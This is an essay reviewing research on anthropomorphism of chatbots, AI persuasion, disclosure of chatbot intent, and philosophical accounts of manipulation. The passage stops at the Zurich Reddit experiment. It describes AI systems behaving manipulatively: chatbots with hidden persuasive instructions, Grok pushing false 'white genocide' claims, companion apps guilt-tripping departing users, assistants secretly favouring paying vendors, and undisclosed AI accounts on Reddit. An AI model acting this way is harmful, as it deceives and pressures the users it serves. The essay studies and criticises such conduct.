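### Who attributes more

Researchers can't assign people an age or a nationality, so the evidence on who anthropomorphizes most is correlational. The largest differences are between countries. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. That gap is almost twice the effect of the most humanlike design in their second experiment. Some of that gap may exist because people in some countries choose high numbers more readily,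 whatever the question.

The same study found that ratings of human likeness rose with age and then fell, although concern about anthropomorphism often focuses on the young. The peak, calculated from the published coefficients, was in the late forties. *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts in three Reddit forums about AI companions and found that adults anthropomorphized their chatbots more than teenagers did, and women more than men. People who post in these forums are an unusual group, so the result may not apply to other users. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no difference between men and women.

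Loneliness seems to matter less than wanting company. Among the 78 people who completed three weeks with Replika, wanting company on the first day had a correlation of 0.40 with how much they later anthropomorphized it. The correlation for loneliness was 0.03, though a sample this small could miss a weak relationship. Among people who played word games, wanting company had almost no relationship with anthropomorphizing the games, as the three-factor theory would predict if people look for a mind only where they might find company.

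Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2008 experiment in which people who were told they were likely to end up alone attributed more mind to artificial agents. Their own trial suggests that chatbots can also influence how much people want company. After one and two weeks, people assigned to Replika wanted company more than people assigned to word games did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

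People who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano interpret anthropomorphism as linking the desire for company to these effects. But the trial randomized only whether people used Replika, and using it had no detectable effect on loneliness or social health. People who enjoyed the chatbot may simply have rated it generously on every question.

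The evidence on frequency of use is mixed. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, people in the 2023 survey who used such tools more were more likely to attribute consciousness to them. This could be because using a chatbot makes it seem conscious, or because people who feel they are talking to someone use it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no relationship between previous use and perceived human likeness.

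In these American samples, people did not become more likely to see minds in chatbots as chatbots spread. The proportion who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2024. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, ratings of language models' cognitive abilities fell from 5.6 to 5.2 out of 7 between November 2024 and August 2025, although the models had improved. Both comparisons involve different people at each date, and the second survey on consciousness included an extra task. Neither comparison suggests that familiarity alone strengthens the attribution, but the British trial shows that a month with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship can.

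## Are people easier to persuade when a chatbot seems human?

How human a chatbot seems is only weakly linked to how much people trust it. In the experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, humanlike features did not generally increase trust, and Kadambi and colleagues found that trust depended more on competence than on warmth. Many warnings about humanlike chatbots assume that people trust a chatbot more when it seems human, and that people who trust it are easier to persuade. A chatbot that seems human might also persuade people in some other way, for example because contradicting it feels rude. The most direct test is to keep the arguments the same and change only who people think is making them.

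### The same arguments under different labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Each participant described a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o spent two rounds arguing against it. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Separately, they had it write in either a neutral or a more humanlike style. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

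The label "expert" only implied that the partner was human. Among people who saw it, 45 percent later wrote about their partner as a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. But the label also implied expertise, so the effects of seeming human and seeming expert could have cancelled each other out.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, avoided this problem by describing both the AI and the human as experts. They showed 1,601 Americans a written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had generated every message, but some were labelled as the work of an expert AI model, some as the work of a human policy expert, and some had no label. Support rose by 9.7 points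 on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one (95% interval −0.8 to 2.9), and almost the same with the AI label as with no label. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

A more recent experiment found that a chatbot was clearly more persuasive when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person.

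Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sample. They dropped 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, about a third of the human-label group. Such people may be harder to persuade in general, and the researchers had no reason to remove their counterparts from the AI group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the human label's lead from 5.9 points to less than 2.

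### Why people may argue less with a machine

Other experiments found that the AI label was more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more.

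In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The resident might tell her neighbour that the congestion charge is unfair to poorer drivers, hoping to change his mind. If she doesn't bother to tell the chatbot, she misses a chance to work out her own case against the charge. On this account, people become easier to persuade because they see less of a mind in the chatbot.

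It is unclear how widely this applies. Ballot and colleagues also asked people how much they had looked for flaws in what they read, and found no clear difference between the labels. If anything, people reported doing this slightly more when they thought they were talking to an AI. People who distrust vaccines probably care more about defending their view than people who prefer to exercise in the morning.

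*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) suggests another reason an AI label might help. In four experiments, 2,116 people read a message that contradicted their view on a divisive topic such as gun control. When they thought the source was an AI, they considered it less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. They were also more open to the opposing view in the experiments that measured this. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala explains that people tend to assume an opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win.

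Labeling the human source an expert did not remove this suspicion. When the message was about universal healthcare, people thought an expert was more intent on persuading them than ChatGPT was, and the gap was about three times as large as when the human source was another participant. However, people who are more open to a message are not necessarily persuaded by it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

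In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of ending up closer to its view (3 to 83 percent). This also seems to favour an AI label, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign labels. The belief may have made people more receptive, or they may have decided after losing the argument that an opponent who argued so well must be an AI.

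The label experiments look less contradictory when we consider which human each one compared with the AI.

| Study | The supposed human | Which label worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | An "expert" | No clear difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A policy expert | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | A communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training | Human |
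| Tomaino | Another participant | AI |
| Lu and colleagues | Another participant, an expert, an influencer or an advocacy group | AI, for openness to the message |

An advocacy group has an obvious reason to take a side, but someone practising how to discuss difficult topics does not. Ballot and colleagues found that people considered the supposed human more neutral than the AI, and that this difference statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, people considered the AI less biased, and the AI label did better. The advantage seems to go to whichever speaker appears to have less of an agenda.

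This explanation is tentative, because none of these researchers varied the human's apparent agenda while keeping everything else the same. Ballot and colleagues offer two other explanations, that people may be warier of AI advice about their health and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative since the earlier experiments.

### More human but less persuasive

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. People rated it 7.5 points more humanlike out of 100 than the unrestricted AI, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. The restriction also cut the number of claims the AI could make, and seeming somewhat more human did not make up for the lost information. The result therefore doesn't show that seeming human itself makes a chatbot less persuasive. But a campaign that wanted its chatbot to pass for a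 volunteer would have to make it write less, and would probably lose more persuasiveness than it gained.

People can also find a chatbot sympathetic without mistaking it for a person. In the fundraising experiment, people rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

An identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI, while an intent disclosure tells them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each talked with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies, on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy".

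The first group saw no disclosure. The second saw a prominent label before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that AI had generated the content. The third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. The card revealed which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had been instructed to rely on facts and hide its goal. The chatbot was identical for everyone and had no information about what people had seen.

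Attitudes moved towards the policy by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the identity disclosure and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. These figures compare attitudes before and after the conversation. No group had a neutral conversation for comparison, so they may include changes that persuasion did not cause. If 2 points of each change would have happened anyway, the persuasive effect would have fallen from 10.6 points with no disclosure to 4.3 with the intent disclosure, or by about 60 percent instead of half. The difference in points between the groups would stay the same. The intent disclosure reduced the change by 6.8 points compared with the identity disclosure alone (4.4 to 9.3).

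The identity disclosure could hardly have made a difference, because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one. So the result doesn't show that a label is useless where people might otherwise mistake an AI for a human, as with posts on social media or a chatbot that someone takes for a campaign volunteer.

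Intent disclosure probably works by increasing persuasion knowledge, people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and their understanding of how. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out this concept in 1994. For example, the chatbot might tell the resident that traffic in another city fell by a fifth after a similar charge. If she thinks the chatbot is only there to inform her, she may accept this as a typical result. If she knows it has instructions to persuade her, she is more likely to wonder which cities it left out.

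People's answers after the conversation fit this explanation. Those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.7 points higher on persuasion knowledge, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw only the label. They also found the conversation more manipulative and argued against it more in their heads, but they were not clearly angrier. They didn't rush through the conversation, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. Because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions only after measuring attitudes, they can't establish that the reactions caused the smaller change.

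It is also unclear which part of the disclosure mattered. Everyone already knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot, so its goal can't have been a complete surprise. The order to hide that goal may have alarmed people more. If so, a campaign might lose less from disclosing its instructions if they told the chatbot to argue for the charge without telling it to conceal anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices, and that a deployer can lie in them.

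People who saw the intent disclosure also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Their attitudes still moved by 6.3 points, so knowing about an attempt at persuasion doesn't make people immune to it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people also readily recognized that the openly persuasive chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still had a substantial effect.

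### General warnings about AI

A general warning about language models can make people harder to persuade, even if it doesn't reveal their chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had people read a paragraph before a political conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that others can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent (37 to 59 percent).

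Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no clear difference. The warning reduced the change by 3.2 points without this information and 3.5 points with it, although both estimates were imprecise. A reminder that a chatbot can have an agenda may be enough to make some people look for one.

The 48 percent figure may overstate the warning's effect. In another analysis of the same experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4). People who saw no warning changed by 8.4 points on average, so this would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations differ because a small reduction in points is a large percentage on topics where attitudes hardly moved even without the warning. The evidence that the warning helped is good, but "half" is a rough estimate of how much.

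Overall trust in AI did not clearly fall, which is evidence against the assumption that persuasion depends on trust. People can apparently become more careful in one conversation without trusting AI less in general.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a more partisan warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct the belief in three rounds. Before the first round, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

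The stronger warning reduced the correction by 28 percent (16 to 40 percent) and the milder one by 23 percent. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger one. In the transcripts, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans.

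These participants were resisting accurate information, so their resistance did not protect them. A politician who called a chatbot biased could make supporters less willing to accept its corrections, whether or not the accusation was fair. Orchinik and Rand's warning might have the same drawback, because they tested it only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. A better warning would help people reject weak arguments and still accept good ones, but neither experiment shows how to write one.

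### Personality and closeness

The strongest reason to worry about humanlike chatbots may be that they can affect people's feelings, which a label in a survey hardly does. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. 360 people each spent three minutes with one version, then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give to a fictional wildlife charity.

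The personalities changed people's moods and their opinions of the chatbot, but the differences in donations between the eight versions could have been due to chance. The pessimistic versions raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, though this result was borderline, and people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and considered them less competent. If the difference in donations is real, sadness or urgency must have increased donations despite the lower trust.

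People who felt closer to the chatbot did give more, by about €1 for each point on a seven-point scale of closeness. But they rated their closeness after deciding what to give, and people who have just agreed to a request may feel warmer towards whoever made it. Genç and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots raised more money when people perceived them as human. Their own experiment was small and involved no real money, so it could have missed a modest effect of personality.

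A sympathetic manner may matter more for whether people want another conversation. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most extreme political views of 1,035 Americans, who knew they were talking to an AI. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than people who chatted about something else. When the chatbot also acknowledged their views and asked questions, they felt warmer towards human opponents and were more willing to talk to people and chatbots who disagreed with them.

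Humanlike behaviour could increase a chatbot's influence without making any one conversation more persuasive. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent more messages to the more humanlike chatbots they tested. A chatbot that people enjoy returning to has more chances to change their minds.

Companion chatbots have this advantage, and none of the label experiments tested them. Their users may have talked to the same character every day for months, and may care what it thinks of them or avoid arguing to protect the relationship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and the same may be true of messages from a chatbot that someone regards as a friend.

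The longer studies give only hints about this. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people grew more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice, but the chatbot was not trying to change their political opinions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions tended to change little, even after repeated conversations with an AI that argued with them. People who trusted language models more were more susceptible to changes of opinion, but the study did not assign people different levels of trust, so some other trait might explain the link. Neither study covers people who turn to a companion chatbot for comfort and then hear its view of an election.

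### Which attributions matter

In a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, believing that the speaker is human seems to have little effect on persuasion by itself. The effect of perceived expertise is harder to judge because nobody compared an AI that people thought was an expert with one they thought was not. Gallegos and colleagues presented both the human and the AI as experts, and Boissin and colleagues combined the claim of expertise with a hint that the speaker was human.

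There is better evidence that perceived neutrality and intent affect persuasion. People changed their minds less when they had reason to think a chatbot opposed their party or was instructed to persuade them. Disclosing intent had the larger effect, but it was tested in a separate experiment with different issues and a more detailed notice, so we can't conclude that intent matters more than neutrality.

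These results complicate the idea that attributing agency to a chatbot makes people easier to persuade. Ballot and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much agency people attributed to the AI and how much their beliefs changed (a correlation of 0.02). Attributing agency could make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on what they think the chatbot wants. The resident may defer to the chatbot's opinion if she believes it studied the evidence and came to support the charge, but she has a reason to resist if she believes it is determined to get her vote.

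## When is it wrong to deploy a persuasive or humanlike AI?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its effect on their attitudes. A campaign therefore has a reason to hide its chatbot's instructions. Many people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their definitions lead to different verdicts on three kinds of chatbot.

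The congestion-charge campaign's chatbot gives the resident forty true facts in favour of the charge and none against it. A second chatbot presents itself as a neutral guide to the referendum, but its system prompt instructs it to win her vote and conceal that aim. A third, a companion app, responds to a lonely user's goodnight with a message begging him to stay because it will be all alone without him.

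### What makes influence manipulative

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

The clearest example of bypassing reason is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking. A chatbot can hardly work like that, because its users have to read and understand what it writes. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a weaker view, that manipulation is influence people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. However, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call the nagging manipulative.

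The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a trickery account of manipulation in 1996. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. This explains why Iago's treatment of Othello is manipulation, but it doesn't explain why a child nagging a parent would be, since the parent may end up with no false belief or misplaced emotion.

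Treating manipulation as a form of pressure explains nagging better. A manipulator can make refusal unpleasant without making it impossible, as when a doctor lets a patient know that she will be upset if he doesn't take his medicine. But Iago manipulates Othello without such pressure, and most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that some manipulation depends on it.

Noggle's Mistake Account, published in 2025, tries to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of getting people to make mistakes. Trickery leads people into faulty beliefs or emotions, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgment. A parent nagged into buying a phone, for example, still thinks it is a bad idea. One difficulty is that the parent may sensibly decide that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen also questions whether the badness of a mistake can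 explain why manipulation is wrong. Cohen thinks manipulation has no strict definition and is often harmless, as when someone uses a little charm to put a nervous guest at ease.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk accepts that the trickery account covers many typical cases but argues that it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his own account as one focused on carelessness, in which a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons.

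| Account | Forty true facts | Hidden instructions | Pleading companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if she can't tell that the facts are one-sided | Manipulative | Not manipulative, because the plea is in plain view |
| Trickery | Manipulative if the selection misleads her | Manipulative, because she mistakes an advocate for a guide | Manipulative if his guilt is unwarranted |
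| Pressure | No pressure, so no verdict | No pressure, so no verdict | Manipulative |
| Noggle's Mistake Account | Manipulative if the selection misleads her | Manipulative | Manipulative if his guilt is unwarranted or he stays against his better judgment |
| Klenk's carelessness | Depends on whether the campaign cares if the facts inform her | Manipulative if the deployer would use whatever worked | Manipulative if the developer cares only that he stays |

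### Forty true facts

The chatbot with forty facts is the hardest to judge because everything it writes is a reason. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) say persuasion is rational if the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons, the other person changes it because she recognizes those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The conversation seems to meet these conditions if the campaign counts as the persuader and the chatbot as its tool.

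Rational persuasion can still be wrong. In an example from Mitchell and Douglas, Daphne knows that a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She deceives him using only true statements: the shop normally opens at this hour, it is a weekday, and nobody has mentioned a closure.

Unlike Daphne, the campaign may sincerely believe its conclusion. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses persuaders who leave out a true fact because they fear it would mislead the listener into rejecting a conclusion they think correct. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Suppose the campaign knows hospital cleaners will have to pay the charge, and its chatbot never mentions them. If the resident knows she is talking to the campaign, she can expect one-sided arguments, as she would from a politician or a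 salesperson, and look for the other side elsewhere. But if the campaign presents the same forty facts through an apparently neutral assistant, it manipulates her, because she has no compelling reason to expect that anything was left out.

Breakey also excuses persuaders who leave out objections because they lack time, but this excuse weakens as a discussion gets longer. A chatbot that gives forty facts in favour of the charge also has time to mention an objection.

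Knowing that the chatbot is one-sided doesn't give the resident a way to check what it tells her. If it made claims as fast as the AI that faced the elite debaters, about 37 in 14 minutes, she would have less than 25 seconds for each, including the time she spends typing. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that giving reasons in a language or jargon the listener can't understand is manipulation masked as rational persuasion. The resident understands each of the forty sentences, but she is in a similar position if she can't assess them.

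When people accept facts they can't check from doctors and encyclopedias, they usually have some reason to trust the source, such as its record or the penalties it faces for getting things wrong. The resident has little such reason to trust the campaign's chatbot, and listeners in the experiments hardly noticed when a chatbot's claims were false.

Whether the forty facts manipulate her therefore depends partly on why they persuade her, and experiments have not settled that question. If one fact convinces her, she can name her reason and reconsider it later. If only the length of the list impresses her, she has not responded to the reasons, and the conversation no longer meets Mitchell and Douglas's conditions. By Noggle's standard she has made a mistake, because the length of a one-sided list is little evidence of where the balance of evidence lies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional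 Language Statistics* (2024) reports a similar distinction: rationally persuaded people understand how and why their beliefs changed, while manipulated people feel "played".

The campaign can't tell which of these happened in a particular conversation, but it can make the better one more likely by using fewer facts, linking to its sources and including the strongest objection. This need not make it much less persuasive, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that shorter arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as longer ones.

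### Hidden instructions

Deployers have ordinary reasons to keep a system prompt private, such as preventing competitors from copying it. Secrecy becomes deceptive when the prompt contains a purpose that would change how users read the answers. A method of persuasion passes Breakey's "sunlight test" if it would still work on a listener who understood it. The chatbot tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr partly passes, since it kept about half its effect when people were warned. The lost half was not necessarily due to manipulation, because warnings can also make people discount good arguments.

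xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had not asked for a political argument. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing the prompts. No such genocide was taking place, so the claims were deceptive, but they would have been objectionable even if true. Mitchell and Douglas point out that a persuader can lack the standing to persuade. Their example is an acquaintance who presses good arguments about abortion on a pregnant woman who has not asked for advice. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about baseball hasn't invited its developer to give a view on South Africa.

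People noticed what Grok was doing because it was so clumsy. The covert remarks about basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues were much subtler and barely changed anyone's opinion. Even with so little effect, such remarks would be objectionable if a company used them on its customers, because it would be trying to influence people who had come for help with something else and did not know its aim.

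### Companions that plead

A team led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to keep users from leaving, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if the character were physically holding them back. In experiments, these replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as neutral replies did. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. One of the six apps, designed for well-being, did not use the tactics, which shows that companion apps can do without them.

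The anger suggests that these replies often work by pressure, and that some people stay when they would rather leave. This also supports calling the replies manipulative under Noggle's Mistake Account. Whether they are manipulative under the trickery account is less certain, because that depends on whether the user's guilt is appropriate. He has nothing to feel guilty about if the app feels nothing when he logs off, but some concern would be reasonable if it could really suffer from loneliness. The pressure account doesn't depend on this, since it can be wrong to use even genuine distress to stop someone from going to bed.

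Perhaps nobody at the company decided that the app should plead. Software that tries many replies and keeps the ones that prolong conversations could start guilt-tripping users by itself. Some philosophers would then deny that the app manipulates anyone, because it has no intentions. Others think that software can manipulate in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the option of attributing the manipulation to designers who took too little care to avoid it. This seems to best describe a company that rewards its app for keeping people talking and never checks how it does so.

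### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, and the examples so far involve both. Outcome harm comes from what people do or believe after being persuaded. Process harm comes from persuasion that weakens their ability to decide for themselves. Manipulation can cause both. On this view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

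Companies' rules have mostly targeted bad outcomes, such as self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of persuasion because outcomes vary widely between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. A deployer often can't predict which will happen, but it can check whether its chatbot uses guilt or false claims. El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering as the riskiest mechanisms, with humanlike features in the middle and personalization at the bottom. They concede that the ranking "is not an exact science".

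The forty facts are hard to classify under this scheme. Presenting relevant facts counts as rational persuasion, which should involve no process harm. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can direct attention away from more important information. Mitchell and Douglas's examples likewise suggest that a process can be unfair even if every reason given is true.

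Most philosophers don't think process harm settles the matter. A common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. An interrogator might be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but it would still be better to get the answer honestly if possible.

### Benefits and dangers of deployment

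The most attractive uses of persuasive AI often don't require deception. Chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who knew they were talking to an AI, so someone who wants to correct false beliefs has little excuse for hiding that a chatbot is an AI. In the fundraising experiment, Claude raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. A charity that refused to use such a tool might give up money that could help children, but it would also have to consider donors who can't afford to give.

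Small groups may have the most to gain from persuasive AI. A few residents opposed to the congestion charge could hardly afford professional canvassers. Caffier and colleagues note that volunteers and office staff with no specialized fundraising training probably write many charities' social media appeals. A language model can competently argue such people's case for very little money.

Cheap AI advocacy helps small groups most where they previously had no advocate, but their richer opponents can use the same AI. The main expense is getting people to talk to it, so the side with more money can pay for more conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also warns that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign with a weaker case could beat one with better arguments.

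In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) thinks some fears about persuasive AI are overblown but worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss public questions. Even if every small group had a chatbot, most would depend on models from a few developers, who decide what those models will argue. The Grok episode showed how one change to a prompt can affect conversations with many people at once. A newspaper owner can also slant coverage, but that slant is easier to criticize because anyone can read the newspaper, while chatbot conversations are mostly private.

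Privacy also makes it easier to tell different people different things. Mitchell and Douglas discuss a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, leaving out whatever would lose votes with each audience. Mitchell argues elsewhere that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even when all the arguments are rational. The congestion-charge chatbot could tell drivers about emptier roads and cyclists about cleaner air, and never tell either group about a drawback that mattered to them. Personalization adds little to persuasiveness on average, but the objection is that people don't learn about such drawbacks, however many of them change their minds.

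Selling raises the same problem of divided loyalties. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research which found that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases, though this doesn't show how often companies steer their customers. Shoppers can expect a store's own chatbot to favour the store's products. But someone who asks a general assistant for the best washing machine expects advice, so an assistant that secretly favours whichever manufacturer pays its developer deceives them, even if everything it says about the machine is true.

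Defenders of advertising have long argued that critics exaggerate its power over consumers. Critics may exaggerate the power of chatbots too, but hiding a commission from shoppers would be deceptive even if few of them bought a worse product as a result. The strongest objections therefore apply to assistants that secretly serve someone other than the user, and much less to a campaign or charity that openly argues its case with accurate claims.

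### Whether humanlike design deceives

A humanlike chatbot can give a false impression of what it is even when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues see some process harm in humanlike features to the extent that they create a false impression of being human. A clear notice that the user is talking to an AI should remove much of this harm. But they also argue that because AI systems have no emotions or bonds, behaviour meant to build trust always risks deceiving people into thinking the system has an inner life, and a notice wouldn't remove that risk.

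Humanlike features are best judged separately. A chatbot that writes "I found three bus routes" uses the first person as a grammatical convenience, and few users would draw false conclusions from it. A name is also harmless in most settings, but it becomes deceptive if a campaign calls its chatbot Emily and lets a resident assume that Emily is a volunteer. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a human name and an informal style did not clearly make people think a chatbot was more conscious.

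When a chatbot expresses a feeling, as in "I'll be lonely without you," it makes a claim about itself and gives the user a reason to act. Knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't tell the user whether the claim is true. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that expressed feelings and sought a relationship made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, although everyone knew they were talking to a machine. El-Sayed and colleagues assume that AI has no mental states, so they treat such claims as false. Someone who thinks the question is open can't call them false as confidently, but can still object that the developer has no good evidence for them.

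A common reply is that people knowingly enjoy fiction. Theatre audiences weep for characters they know don't exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions may not be wrong at all in drama. A user who asks a companion app to play a jealous vampire has agreed to a similar fiction, and a warning every few lines would spoil it.

This is a good defence of the vampire, but it doesn't cover everything the character might do. An actor playing a beggar doesn't collect real money from the audience, who can go home when the play ends. When the character begs a user to renew his subscription or stay up another hour, the fiction affects a real decision in a way that benefits the company, and the user probably didn't agree to that when he agreed to an exciting story. The defence is also weaker for users who no longer treat the relationship as a story.

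Others reply that warmth helps people. Someone who is embarrassed about debt or illness may find it easier to describe the problem to a friendly chatbot than to a cold one. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that some people willingly use persuasive services to lose weight or learn a skill. The evidence on whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness is less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano detected no such benefit from Replika, but their trial was small, and the average could conceal benefits to some users and harm to others.

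Developers can make a chatbot warm without having it claim to suffer. It can say "That sounds exhausting" without claiming any feelings of its own. A companion app can remember that its user has an interview in the morning, wish him luck, and let him go to bed. In the study by Kadambi and colleagues, an ordinarily friendly chatbot seemed about as humanlike as a very warm one, so users would probably lose little if developers left out the more extravagant declarations of feeling.

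## What may researchers do to people in order to study AI persuasion?

Researchers who study how a chatbot with hidden instructions affects people have to hide those instructions from participants. Participants who know that a chatbot will try to persuade them may argue back more, or give the answers they think the researchers want. But if researchers don't tell them, they haven't consented to the attempt. The most realistic experiments are therefore the hardest to justify, and the best-known one ended in a scandal.

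### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich replied to 1,061 of these posts from accounts that looked human but posted text written by language models. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content. The researchers have stayed anonymous, but a draft of their results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the method.

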